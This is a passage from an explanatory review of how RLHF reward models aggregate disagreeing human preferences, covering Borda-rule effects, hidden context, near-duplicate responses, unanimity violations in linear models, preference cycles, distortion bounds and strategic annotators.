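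If we remove C, A beats B by 0.04. So including C changes the winner, even though everyone thinks C is worse than B. The Borda count is known for violating Arrow's independence condition in this way. The winner also depends on which pairs annotators compare. If they compared A with B and A with C but never B with C, A would again come first. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this dependence on the dataset a key limitation of RLHF.

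A majority larger than 51% can lose too. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three people out of five rank blue first, then red, then green, and the other two rank red first, then green, then blue. With two points for each first place and one for each second place, red wins with 7 points, ahead of blue with 6 and green with 2. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) finds that reward learning can go against majorities even when annotators compare every pair equally often.

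Whether this is a defect depends on what one wants from the rule. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability, so it tends to choose compromises over responses that some people love and others hate. Critics reply that it favours bland responses. In the running example, the fit chooses the compromise, B, in both cases, although B's average utility is higher than A's in Case I and lower in Case II.

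The rule also rewards people for lying about their preferences. If the 51 people who want A falsely say they prefer C to B whenever they see that pair, B's total falls to 0.98 and C's rises to 1.00, so A wins with 1.02.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat disagreement between people as one case of hidden context, which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. If developers pool everyone's answers, the annotator's identity is hidden context, and so are the date, her momentary errors and the instructions she was following. The Borda result covers all of these because the fitted reward model depends only on the overall share of answers favouring each option in a comparison.

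In one example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less often, which helps the majority slightly and may deprive poorer students of information they need to afford college.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context shifts the utility of every response by independent random amounts from the same distribution, as noise does in the Bradley–Terry model, then under a mild further condition the fitted reward model ranks responses by average utility. Otherwise the ranking can be wrong even when the majority and the average agree. Suppose 60% of people value response X at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value Y at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values Z at 2. X has the highest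 average utility, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But the reward model scores Y highest, because Y beats Z 90% of the time and X beats Z only 60% of the time.

They first tested the theory on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 had a utility equal to its number. For options from 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin toss set the utility to either twice the number or zero. Each option's average utility therefore equalled its number, but the learned utilities closely followed the Borda score, which falls sharply at 0.8. Option 1 has the highest average utility, but its Borda score is the same as that of option 0.45.

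Their other experiment used HH-RLHF, in which some annotators had picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The prompts originally revealed which instruction an annotator was following, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then fitted reward models based on Llama 2, a small language model, and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response.

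In distributional preference learning, the reward model gives each response a range of possible scores. One version describes the range by a mean and a variance, and the other by probabilities for ten fixed scores. A cautious system can then rate a response by the bottom 1% of its range.

| Labels and method | Preferred the harmful response | Picked the more helpful response to harmless prompts |
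|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, judged cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, ten fixed scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, judged cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Pooling labels for helpfulness and harmlessness produced a reward model that scored a harmful answer higher a quarter of the time, because a jailbroken answer is often more helpful than a refusal. The new method reduced this only when the researchers judged responses cautiously. It also detected the conflict between the two standards without data on which one each label followed. In the mean-and-variance version, differences between responses explained 53% of the variation in scores for the pooled data, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness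 alone.

The researchers built this conflict into the data and tested reward models without training a chatbot on them. The experiment shows that pooling can do damage, but the effect could be quite different in size in an ordinary dataset. Caution is also a rule for combining people's views, and it gives a near-veto to whoever objects most strongly. That suits harmful requests better than disputes about taste or politics.

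### Majority labels and single annotators

Some developers collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent systems do this because their developers regard the size of the majority as noise. Keeping only the majority's choice replaces the Borda rule with Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. In the running example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A now comes first.

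Other datasets have only one judgement of each pair. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Xiao and colleagues proved in 2025 that RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency under this assumption. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines this property as ranking one option above another if and only if most voters do. The result is compatible with the Borda theorem because a pair's single label is also its majority in the data. A response's total of win shares then equals the number of contests it wins, so the Borda and Copeland rules agree. If the labels are consistent with some ranking, the fitted rewards reproduce that ranking.

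The majority in the data may not be the majority in the population. Suppose we pick one person at random to label each pair in the running example. Everyone prefers B to C, but the other two labels are close to 50/50. A wins both its comparisons only 26% of the time, and B comes first 49% of the time. The other 25% of the time, the labels form a Condorcet cycle and all three responses get the same score.

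A reward model also learns from many similar prompts. If thousands of prompts pose roughly the same choice and a different person labels each one, the labels will in effect reproduce the 51–49 split, and the Borda result should apply approximately. So the single-annotator result may explain why RLHF does well on questions on which people mostly agree, but it gives less reason for confidence in RLHF where they do not.

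### Near-duplicate responses

Language models produce many versions of the same answer, and the Borda rule counts each version as a separate opponent. If the group sizes in the running example were 70 and 30 instead of 51 and 49, A would win with a total of 1.40 to B's 1.30. Adding a paraphrase of C that everyone considers just as good as C would give A another 0.70, but it would give B a full point because everyone prefers B to the paraphrase. B would then win by 2.30 to 2.10, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

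Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call near-identical responses approximate clones. They want a reward model to give clones nearly the same score, and the other scores to stay almost the same when someone adds a clone. They prove that standard reward learning fails this test. Developers can delete exact copies, but no clear line separates a paraphrase from a new answer. Someone who wanted to influence the model could also add clones deliberately.

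Their remedy is to give less weight to responses that closely resemble others. They represent each response as a point in space, with similar responses close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other candidate. They then multiply the penalty for each comparison by the weights of both responses. In the example, suppose A, B and C each had a weight of 1/3, and C now shares its weight equally with the paraphrase, leaving each with 1/6. A's weighted total is 0.7 × 1/3 + 0.7 × 1/6 + 0.7 × 1/6 = 0.47, and B's is 0.3 × 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 0.43, so A wins again.

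Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones if people's preferences change smoothly from one point to the next. In their test on answers to a single prompt, with language models as annotators, adding clones changed the standard fit much more than the weighted one. Someone still has to decide which answers count as similar. If the measure of distance puts a polite refusal close to a rude one, for example, the method will treat them as one answer, though annotators may care a great deal about the difference. The weighted fit also still follows the Borda rule, so B still wins the original example with groups of 51 and 49.

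### Loss functions for other voting rules

A designer who prefers a different rule could change the loss function, but pairwise data don't contain everything a voting rule might need. A rule that counts first choices, for example, can't work from pairwise shares alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that award points for each position in a person's ranking, only Borda's and its rescalings can. Copeland's rule, which doesn't award points by position, also needs only the shares.

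An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, design losses for two other rules. One is Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual choices. In the running example the ranking A, B, C contradicts 98 choices out of 300 and B, A, C contradicts 100, so A wins. The new loss for each comparison is

1 / (1 + exp((r(winner) − r(loser)) / τ)).

When τ is small, this loss is close to 0 if the scores rank a pair as the annotator did and close to 1 if they do not, so the total loss is roughly the number of judgements that the scores contradict. This loss never exceeds 1, whereas the logistic loss keeps growing as the scores become more wrong, and is about 10 when the loser's score is 10 points higher than the winner's. An and colleagues prove that as τ shrinks, the best fit approaches the ranking that Kemeny's rule chooses or, if the reward model cannot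 represent that ranking, the best one it can represent.

Their loss for Copeland's rule has weaker support. They prove that it gives the majority's choice the higher score for any single pair, but they prove the same of the logistic loss, which follows the Borda rule when there are many pairs. In its sharpest form, the new loss is +1 for each choice that the scores contradict and −1 for each choice they match, so minimising it minimises contradictions, which is Kemeny's rule again. Copeland's and Kemeny's rules pick the same winner whenever one response beats every other by a majority, so the difference matters mainly when there are cycles.

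In simulations with five to nine options, the logistic loss often missed an option that beat every other option by a majority. The Kemeny loss always found it, and the Copeland loss found it when the majorities were stable. Unlike the logistic loss, both new losses are almost flat when the scores are badly wrong, so training gets little signal where the scores need the most correction. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, also warn that properties designers encourage through a loss function can fail without any visible sign. The simulations gave every option its own freely adjustable score, which is impossible for a chatbot's reward model because it has to score responses that no annotator has seen.

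## What goes wrong when one function must score every response

The Borda result also assumes that each response's score can be adjusted independently, but a chatbot's reward model ties its scores together. Its language model converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers called features. In the simplest design, a last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. The weights are the same for every response, so changing a weight to correct one score also changes many others.

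Shared weights also make the reward model useful, because they let it score a new response from its features. If people prefer shorter responses and friendlier ones, a linear model will give a higher score to a response that is both, even if nobody has judged such a response.

### How training can reverse a unanimous preference

When each response can receive any score, the fitted reward function satisfies unanimity, meaning that it scores B above C if everyone prefers B to C. This is because anyone who prefers C to some third response also prefers B to it, which gives B the higher Borda score. Luise Ge and colleagues prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a linear reward model can score C above B even if every annotator has compared every pair and all of them prefer B.

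*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) illustrates the problem using one person, three responses and two features. Suppose the person's own weights are 0.5 and 1. We fit a linear reward model to her choices with the logistic loss and require the squares of its two weights to add up to 1. The weights with the lowest loss are then about 1.00 and 0.06.

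| Response | Features | Her utility | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Y | −0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Z | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

She prefers Y to Z, but the model scores Z higher. A linear function can rank all three correctly, since her own weights do. But the logistic loss keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser grows, even when their order is already right. X differs from both Y and Z by about one unit of the first feature, so a large first weight widens two gaps at once. Y and Z are so close together that their comparison adds about 0.7 to the loss whatever the weights are. The fitted weights have a total loss of 1.34, while her own weights, rescaled to meet the same limit, have a total loss of 1.68.

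Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on the weights to a budget. A comparison has more influence over how training uses this budget if many others point in the same direction, or if its two responses have very different features. Without the limit, training could multiply the person's own weights by an ever larger number, and every penalty would shrink towards zero. Disagreement between people has a similar effect to an explicit limit. If 60% prefer one response to another, the average penalty is lowest when the preferred response scores 0.41 higher, and it rises if the gap widens.

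Ge and colleagues' proof uses two groups of people and no explicit limit. To illustrate it, suppose responses differ in length and friendliness. Sixty people out of 100 value both equally, and the other 40 want short answers and don't care about friendliness. Three responses have (length, friendliness) values of (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The 60 rank them in that order, and the 40 rank them in reverse. The first response beats the second by the same majority as the second beats the third, so the best scores are evenly spaced, at 0.54, 0.27 and 0. A weight of 0.27 on length and zero on friendliness produces exactly these scores.

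Next we add a near-copy of each response. Each copy is very slightly shorter than its original. The third copy is also friendlier, and its gain in friendliness is twice its loss in length, so all 100 people prefer it to the original. If the copies are close enough to the originals, the best weights hardly change. The reward model therefore lowers the third copy's score for being shorter and barely raises it for being friendlier.

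The same example violates pairwise majority consistency. The 60 people are a majority on every pair, and a linear function could reproduce their whole ranking, but training produces a different ranking. The theorem covers a broad class of convex losses, in which each further point of error adds at least as much to the loss as the one before. This class includes the logistic loss and two common alternatives, the exponential and hinge losses.

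### Other rules and larger models

Some of the alternative voting rules have the same problem. Developers who keep only the majority's choice for each pair recover pairwise majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues prove that every linear method using only majority choices can violate unanimity. Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices, satisfies unanimity when any ranking is possible, but can violate it when limited to rankings that a linear function can produce.

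They also design a rule that satisfies both requirements. It considers only linear functions that agree with every unanimous preference. From the responses that these functions can rank first, it picks the one that beats the most others by majority vote, then fills second place the same way, and so on. A computer can do this efficiently for a fixed list of responses. The rule doesn't need anyone's complete ranking, but it needs to know which preferences are unanimous and which response in each pair the majority prefers. A dataset with one annotator per pair doesn't contain this information. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes another algorithm for linear reward models. On artificial and real preference data, it produced fewer violations of unanimity and majority consistency than the standard fit, but it is not yet known how to run it efficiently on a large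 number of responses.

A more flexible reward model comes closer to scoring each response freely, but it can still violate unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree. In their example, two thirds of the people want more of the first feature and one third want more of the second. Most of the responses lie on lines along which the second feature falls twice as fast as the first rises. On these responses, a reward equal to minus the sum of the two features gives the best possible scores, and there are enough responses that no other polynomial of the same degree gives those scores. The last response has slightly more of both features than one of the others, so everyone prefers it to that one, but its fitted reward is lower.

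This construction needs 4 responses for polynomials of degree 1 and 112 for degree 10. For any given set of responses, a polynomial of high enough degree can give each one any score and so satisfy unanimity, but no fixed degree is enough for every set. Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more, if the size of their parameters is suitably limited. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots.

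These proofs show that failures are possible, but not how often deployed reward models reverse a unanimous preference. Each proof uses responses arranged to cause the failure. Most of the results also assume fixed features, whereas developers often train the features along with the last layer. Halpern and colleagues say perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice, but they think it is still worth studying because a method that violates it ignores the strongest possible sign of consensus. Unanimity is more plausible when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as Hollender and Kraiczy suggest. A violation would then mean that a less helpful and more harmful response gets the higher reward.

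Researchers could measure the failure rate if they had several judgements of each pair of responses. They could start with the part of the Community Alignment dataset in which many people judged the same responses, and count how often the reward model disagreed with a unanimous judgement.

### Changing which comparisons annotators make

If unbalanced comparisons cause the problem, developers could balance them. Hollender and Kraiczy consider an ideal dataset in which the feature differences between paired responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. They prove that a linear reward model fitted to such data satisfies unanimity, provided that at least two people have different preferences. The guarantee holds for a broad class of convex losses, including the logistic loss, and extends to pairs that no annotator has compared.

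The proof relies on symmetry. If we hold the overall size of the weights constant, each person's contribution to the loss depends only on the angle between the model's weights and her own. Suppose the model gives a lower score to a change that everyone wants. Turning its weights towards that change would reduce the angle to everyone's weights, and so reduce every person's contribution to the loss. The original weights therefore cannot have been the best fit.

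Developers can easily make the differences equal in length by dividing each one by its length before computing the loss. Covering the directions evenly is harder and may require new comparisons. Both conditions matter, since Hollender and Kraiczy also give an example in which the directions are evenly spread but the lengths vary and unanimity fails. They do not yet know how many comparisons a real dataset would need. Whether the directions are evenly spread also depends on how the language model represents responses. Doubling one feature everywhere and halving its weight would leave every score unchanged, but directions that had been equally common would no longer be so.

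Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with ideal data, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect. If 51 people share one set of weights and 49 share another, majority consistency requires the model to adopt the direction of the larger group's weights. If two people moved from the larger group to the smaller one, the model would have to switch entirely to the other direction. In many applications, a designer might reasonably prefer weights between the two.

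### Coarse features and cyclic preferences

A reward model also needs features that distinguish the responses people care about. If two responses have identical features, they get identical scores, however strongly people prefer one of them. But Dong, Yu and Poupart argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that finer features can reveal disagreements that no set of scores could express.

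Because people disagree, some loss is unavoidable even for a predictor that knows exactly what share of people prefer each response in every pair. Dong and colleagues prove that any loss beyond this minimum is the sum of two terms:

- Embedding loss = the average of D(p, p̃)
- Agreement cost = the average of D(p̃, q)

Here p is the true share of people who prefer one response to the other, and q is the share that the reward model predicts. The number p̃ is the average of p over all pairs that have the same features as this one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the extra loss from predicting one share when another is true:

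D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Their example is a Condorcet cycle in which two thirds of people prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores should equal the logarithm of the odds, which is log 2, or about 0.69, for odds of two to one. The three gaps should therefore add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. But for any scores r₁, r₂ and r₃,

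(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₁) = 0.

The best a reward model can do is give all three the same score and predict an even split for every pair.

Suppose three responses have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A model that uses only the first feature cannot distinguish the first response from the third, so it can only fit the average of their comparisons with the second. One third of people prefer the second response to the first, and two thirds prefer it to the third, so the average is one half. The cycle disappears in this representation, and equal scores for all three responses match this average. The table shows the loss for each comparison between two different responses.

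| Features used | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds on both terms. As a representation gains detail without losing any distinctions, the bound on the embedding loss falls or stays the same, and a lower bound on the agreement cost rises or stays the same. The agreement cost is greater when cycles are more common and their majorities are larger.

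They tested this on artificial data and on three real datasets: Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot conversations). The features came from standard language models. As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose in all three datasets. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

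A scoring function that can take any form need not depend on added detail, so more detail cannot raise the lowest achievable total loss. In the example above, the added detail moves loss from one term to the other. If the total rises with more dimensions, the cause must be imperfect fitting or some restriction on the scores. The experiments therefore support the claim that finer features expose more inconsistency, but they are weaker evidence that developers should use coarser ones.

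Training the features and the scores together does not reliably find a good balance either. Dong and colleagues study a process that repeatedly fits a reward model and then shifts the data towards responses with high scores. Neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles necessarily falls from one round to the next. The process can settle only when all the remaining responses have the same reward, so the reward model no longer ranks them. Total excess loss increased over a ten-round simulation.

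### How likely cycles are

How much the loss of agreement matters depends on how often majority preferences form cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when there are no ties, a reward function can agree with the majority on every pair if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. Agreement here requires only that the majority's choice gets the higher score, so when there is a cycle, replacing the Bradley–Terry formula would not help. The running example has no cycle, so a reward function could match every majority there, although the logistic fit does not.

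With three responses there are six possible rankings, and a population is some mixture of people who hold them. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, about 6% of all possible mixtures produced a cycle. They prove that with n responses and at least three annotators, the probability of at least one cycle is no less than

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Cycles therefore become almost certain as the number of responses grows. Dong and colleagues describe this as a result about a growing number of annotators, but the probability approaches one because there are more responses to compare.

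The theorem depends on how annotators form their rankings. In the simpler version, each annotator independently draws a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. The more general version uses the Luce model, in which every response has a positive weight. An annotator picks her first choice at random, with each response's probability proportional to its weight, then her second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits no matter how many responses there are.

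These assumptions weaken the result as an argument against reward models. In the Luce model, the chance that an annotator ranks one response above another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so a reward function can represent the preferences of a very large population perfectly. The cycles arise because a small panel of annotators differs from that population by chance. If the list of responses is fixed and their weights are all different, adding annotators eventually makes cycles rare.

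Real populations may contain cycles that do not disappear with more annotators, and Liu and colleagues cite evidence of cyclic preferences in real-world data. But we cannot infer from the theorem how common such cycles are in judgements of chatbot answers, because people's rankings there reflect shared values and are not independent random draws. Under the theorem, one cycle anywhere among the responses also counts as a failure. With a single cycle among thousands of responses, no reward function could match every majority, but one might still match nearly all of them.

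## What comparisons do not say about strength of preference

A comparison shows which of two responses someone prefers but not by how much, so a reward model could match every majority and still choose a response that serves people badly. The two cases in the running example have the same rankings, so they produce the same comparisons if all 100 people always pick the option they prefer. But B has the higher average utility in Case I, and A has it in Case II.

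No method that uses only these comparisons can be right in both cases, but a method can hedge by choosing at random. If it picks A 48% of the time and B the rest, it achieves about 78% of the best possible average in either case, and any other mix does worse in one of them. More annotators from the same two groups would not help, because they would produce the same percentages.

### What mistakes reveal

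Real annotators are less consistent, and their mistakes contain information about how strongly they feel. The Bradley–Terry formula can describe a single person's choices if we replace the gap between two scores with η times the difference between her utilities. Like β earlier, η measures how strongly her choices depend on that difference. The table shows how often people pick A over B in the running example if everyone has η = 5.

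| | Case I | Case II |
|---|---|---|
| The 51 people who prefer A | 62% | 99% |
| The 49 people who prefer B | 1% | 38% |
| Everyone | 32% | 69% |

People who hardly care often pick the option they like less, so their answers partly cancel out. The two cases now produce different data, and in each, most answers favour the option with the higher average utility. The standard fit also gets both cases right, since B has the highest Borda score in Case I and A has the highest in Case II. But this works only if people make enough mistakes. At η = 20 they make too few, and the fit ranks B first in both cases again.

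If one person judged the same pairs many times, developers could infer the differences between her utilities from her error rates. But they may have only one anonymous answer from each person, so they can estimate only the average chance, over everyone, of picking one response over another. This average loses some information about intensity and gives very strong preferences too little weight, because the logistic curve flattens as the difference in utility grows. At η = 5, raising the difference from 0 to 0.1 makes a person 12 percentage points more likely to pick the better option, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds less than half a point.

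Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use this flattening in *Distortion of AI Alignment* to construct a population on which every method fails. Suppose η = 5 and one of many responses is special. About 4.8% of people value the special response at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.02. The few strong preferences exactly balance the many weak ones, so every comparison comes out at 50–50. The special response has an average utility of 0.048 and the others only 0.019, but no method can identify it from these comparisons except by luck.

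The model also assumes that η is the same for everyone. Choices reveal only η multiplied by the differences in utility, so we can use people's mistakes to put their utilities on a common scale only if everyone is equally careful.

### Distortion

The distortion of a method is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of what the method chooses. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the method may achieve only half of what was possible. Gölz and colleagues consider all populations whose utilities lie between 0 and 1. They let the number of comparisons grow without limit, so any remaining loss comes from the kind of data rather than the amount.

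If people never made mistakes, the distortion of standard reward learning would be infinite. In the running example, standard reward learning chooses B. The 51 people might value A at 1 and B at 0.01, while the 49 value B at 0.01 and A at 0. A's average value would then be 51 times B's, and we could make the ratio as large as we liked by moving B's value closer to zero.

Random mistakes put a limit on the loss. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person provides one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

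(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

when there are many responses. This is close to η/2 unless η is small. Nash learning, a method that does not fit a reward function, attains this bound. For standard reward learning without a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, the distortion is at most the square of this expression, or about η²/4, and at least about η when η is large.

| η | Chance of picking the better response if utilities differ by 1 | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper bound for standard reward learning |
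|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The expression compares the logistic curve's slope at zero, where the curve is steepest, with its average slope between zero and the largest possible difference. If the curve were a straight line, the two slopes would be equal and nothing would be lost. The upper bound for standard reward learning contains this factor twice because the Borda rule compares responses only through the pool of alternatives. The winner's average can be lower than the pool's by one such factor, and comparing the best response with the pool can understate its advantage by another.

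In practice, developers penalise a chatbot for moving far from its original behaviour, and the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with η. In an example by Gölz and colleagues, nearly everyone values response c at 1, a at 1/η and b at 0, while a tiny minority values b at 1 and the others at 0. Almost all comparisons include c, which usually beats both a and b. But the minority's answers give b a slightly better record than a, so b gets a higher score than a. This does no harm if the chatbot can learn to give c. But if the original chatbot almost never gives c and the penalty keeps it that way, training favours b over a, even though a is far better on average. The example only works if annotators see very different responses from those the chatbot usually gives. Gölz and colleagues do not know how bad the distortion can be when annotators see the chatbot's usual responses.

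A low distortion is a useful guarantee. If the model of mistakes is right, a method with a distortion of 2.53 always achieves at least about 40% of the best possible average, whatever people's utilities are. The lower bound means developers cannot promise anything better without more information. But we cannot use either bound to predict how much a deployed chatbot loses, because the population in the proof was designed to make every comparison uninformative. The ratio also depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. Choosing A in Case I loses a factor of 1.86, but adding 1 to everyone's utilities, which changes nobody's preferences, reduces that factor to 1.29.

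Measured losses can be much smaller than the bounds. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. The simulated people always followed their ratings, so the theoretical bound was infinite. They then compared the mix of coffees each method served with the best fixed mix for each of six overlapping groups, such as people with children. In the worst-off group, the average ratio (lower is better) was 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.08 for a new method that can serve different groups different mixes. An even mix of all four coffees scored 1.12, better than Nash learning, because the methods that learned one mix for everybody raised the overall average but left several groups worse off.

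These figures are only partly reassuring, because every mix had to stay fairly close to an even mix, which limits how badly any method can do, and because the calculation treats one person's rating as comparable with another's. Brodkey and colleagues also prove that their method's distortion approaches 1 when nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite and the method is free to choose that favourite, so the worst cases require people to disagree.

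### Richer questions

Developers could recover some of the missing information by asking each person the same question more than once. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Both produce a 50–50 result. If each person answered twice, the two answers would match about half the time in the first population and nearly always in the second.

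This difference matters to anyone who cares about how utility is distributed. Suppose one response gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and half 1. Their averages are equal, but the first scores higher under a rule that multiplies people's utilities. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences if utilities are linear in known features and some mild conditions hold. Developers could then apply any rule they wanted. Asking people to pick the best of three responses also identifies almost everything in a related model.

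Asking each person for more comparisons helps only if the method uses the connections between that person's answers. Gölz and colleagues extend their lower bound to two or more comparisons per person for any rule that rarely chooses a response that loses to every other response by a majority. These rules include the Borda rule and Nash learning. A more complex rule might avoid the bound by examining which answers tend to come from the same person.

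Even then, the method works only if people sometimes make mistakes or if it includes assumptions that link people's utilities for different responses. If people in the running example never made mistakes, their complete rankings would still be the same in both cases.

Developers can also get information about strength of preference from how long annotators take to choose, which they can record without asking extra questions. A quick choice may indicate a strong preference, but it may also mean that the responses being compared were short or that the annotator was careless.

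### The average across types of user

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, ask what a single chatbot should maximise when its users belong to several types with different utilities. They argue for the average, weighted by how common each type is. Comparisons do not fix the zero point of a type's utilities. Adding a constant to one type's utilities can change how responses are ranked by a rule that maximises the utility of the worst-off type, but it does not change how they are ranked by a weighted sum. They prove that, under weak technical conditions, only weighted sums have this property. Weights that count some people more than others would need special justification.

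They also prove that nobody can learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. In one of their examples, three equally common types of user want summaries of different lengths.

| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

At η = 1, the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so the standard fit ranks it first even though it has the lowest average. Shirali and colleagues found similar conflicts in survey data. They estimated the utilities that Republicans, Democrats and others assign to the possible answers to 1,519 questions from the Pew Research Center. For 136 questions, changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the Borda winner without changing the average utilities.

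Knowing which answers came from the same person allows a partial correction. If d is the average difference in utility between two responses and V is the variance of that difference across users, the average chance of picking the first response is approximately

σ(d) + ½σ″(d)V,

where σ is the logistic function and σ″ measures how sharply it bends. Standard training ignores the second term. Common statistical methods cannot estimate V from anonymous data, but they can if each person provides two answers. In a small simulation, standard training favoured the wrong responses, and adding the correction was enough to make it favour the right ones.

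A method is consistent if it finds the right policy given unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues looked for a consistent method that trains a chatbot directly on comparisons, without first fitting a reward model. They assumed that one person of each type labels every pair, and found a consistent method that keeps only the labels on which all types agree.

When comparing a long summary with a medium one, all three types agree on the long one 6.9% of the time and on the medium one 2.5% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 1, which is the sum of the three types' differences in utility (3 − 1 − 1), so dividing it by three gives the average difference. This works because, in the Bradley–Terry model, each type's odds are the exponential of its difference in utility, so multiplying the odds adds the differences. But the types agree only about 9% of the time, so the method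 discards 91% of the labels.

Shirali and colleagues prove that if there are more than three types, any consistent loss function for direct training must ignore every case of disagreement. Developers who want to use all their data must therefore give up either consistency or direct training. They could instead fit a separate reward model for each type, average the scores, and use the average to relabel the data. This requires more training and storage, as well as knowing each annotator's type. The average is also meaningful only if all types make mistakes at the same rate.

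In a test with the language model Llama-3-8B, simulated users preferred long, short or medium-length text. Reward models trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for those trained on unanimous labels. For chatbots trained directly on the labels, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. However, the researchers obtained the unanimous labels by drawing new simulated answers for each pair until all three types of user agreed. The comparison does not include the cost of doing this with real annotators, which would be high.

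### Annotators who misreport their preferences

If developers infer strength of preference from people's answers, people can gain influence by exaggerating. In Case I with η = 5, the 51 people pick A over B only 62% of the time because they barely prefer A. If they always picked A, it would win 51% of its comparisons with B instead of 32%, and nobody could tell their answers from those of people who strongly preferred A.

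More expressive questions can make exaggeration easier. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, let annotators divide 100% between the possible answers instead of picking one. The aggregation rule takes the lowest share that anyone gave each answer and rescales the results to add up to 100%. In their example, one annotator gives the first of two answers 60% and everyone else gives it 20%. If everyone is honest, the first answer gets 33%. If the first annotator claims 87% instead of 60%, the first answer gets 60%, as she wanted. This rule gives a single person unusual power, since she could hardly change a simple average of thousands of reports.

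Park and colleagues propose charging annotators for their influence. Each annotator pays an amount equal to the harm her report does to the others, measured by how much further it moves the result from their reported views. Reporting honestly is then her best strategy, whatever the others report. The scheme assumes that everyone trades money against disagreement with the result at the same rate, which again requires a common scale. It also needs someone with the power to charge annotators, and Park and colleagues suggest a government or a large AI company.

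Without payments, protecting against lying can mean accepting a worse policy. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a method strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting. They show that two existing methods for diverse preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single dishonest annotator can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad by pretending to care about a feature that matters to no one.

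They also prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best average utility. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same person or always choose between the same two options. The first kind does badly when everyone else disagrees with that person, and the second when both options are nearly worthless.

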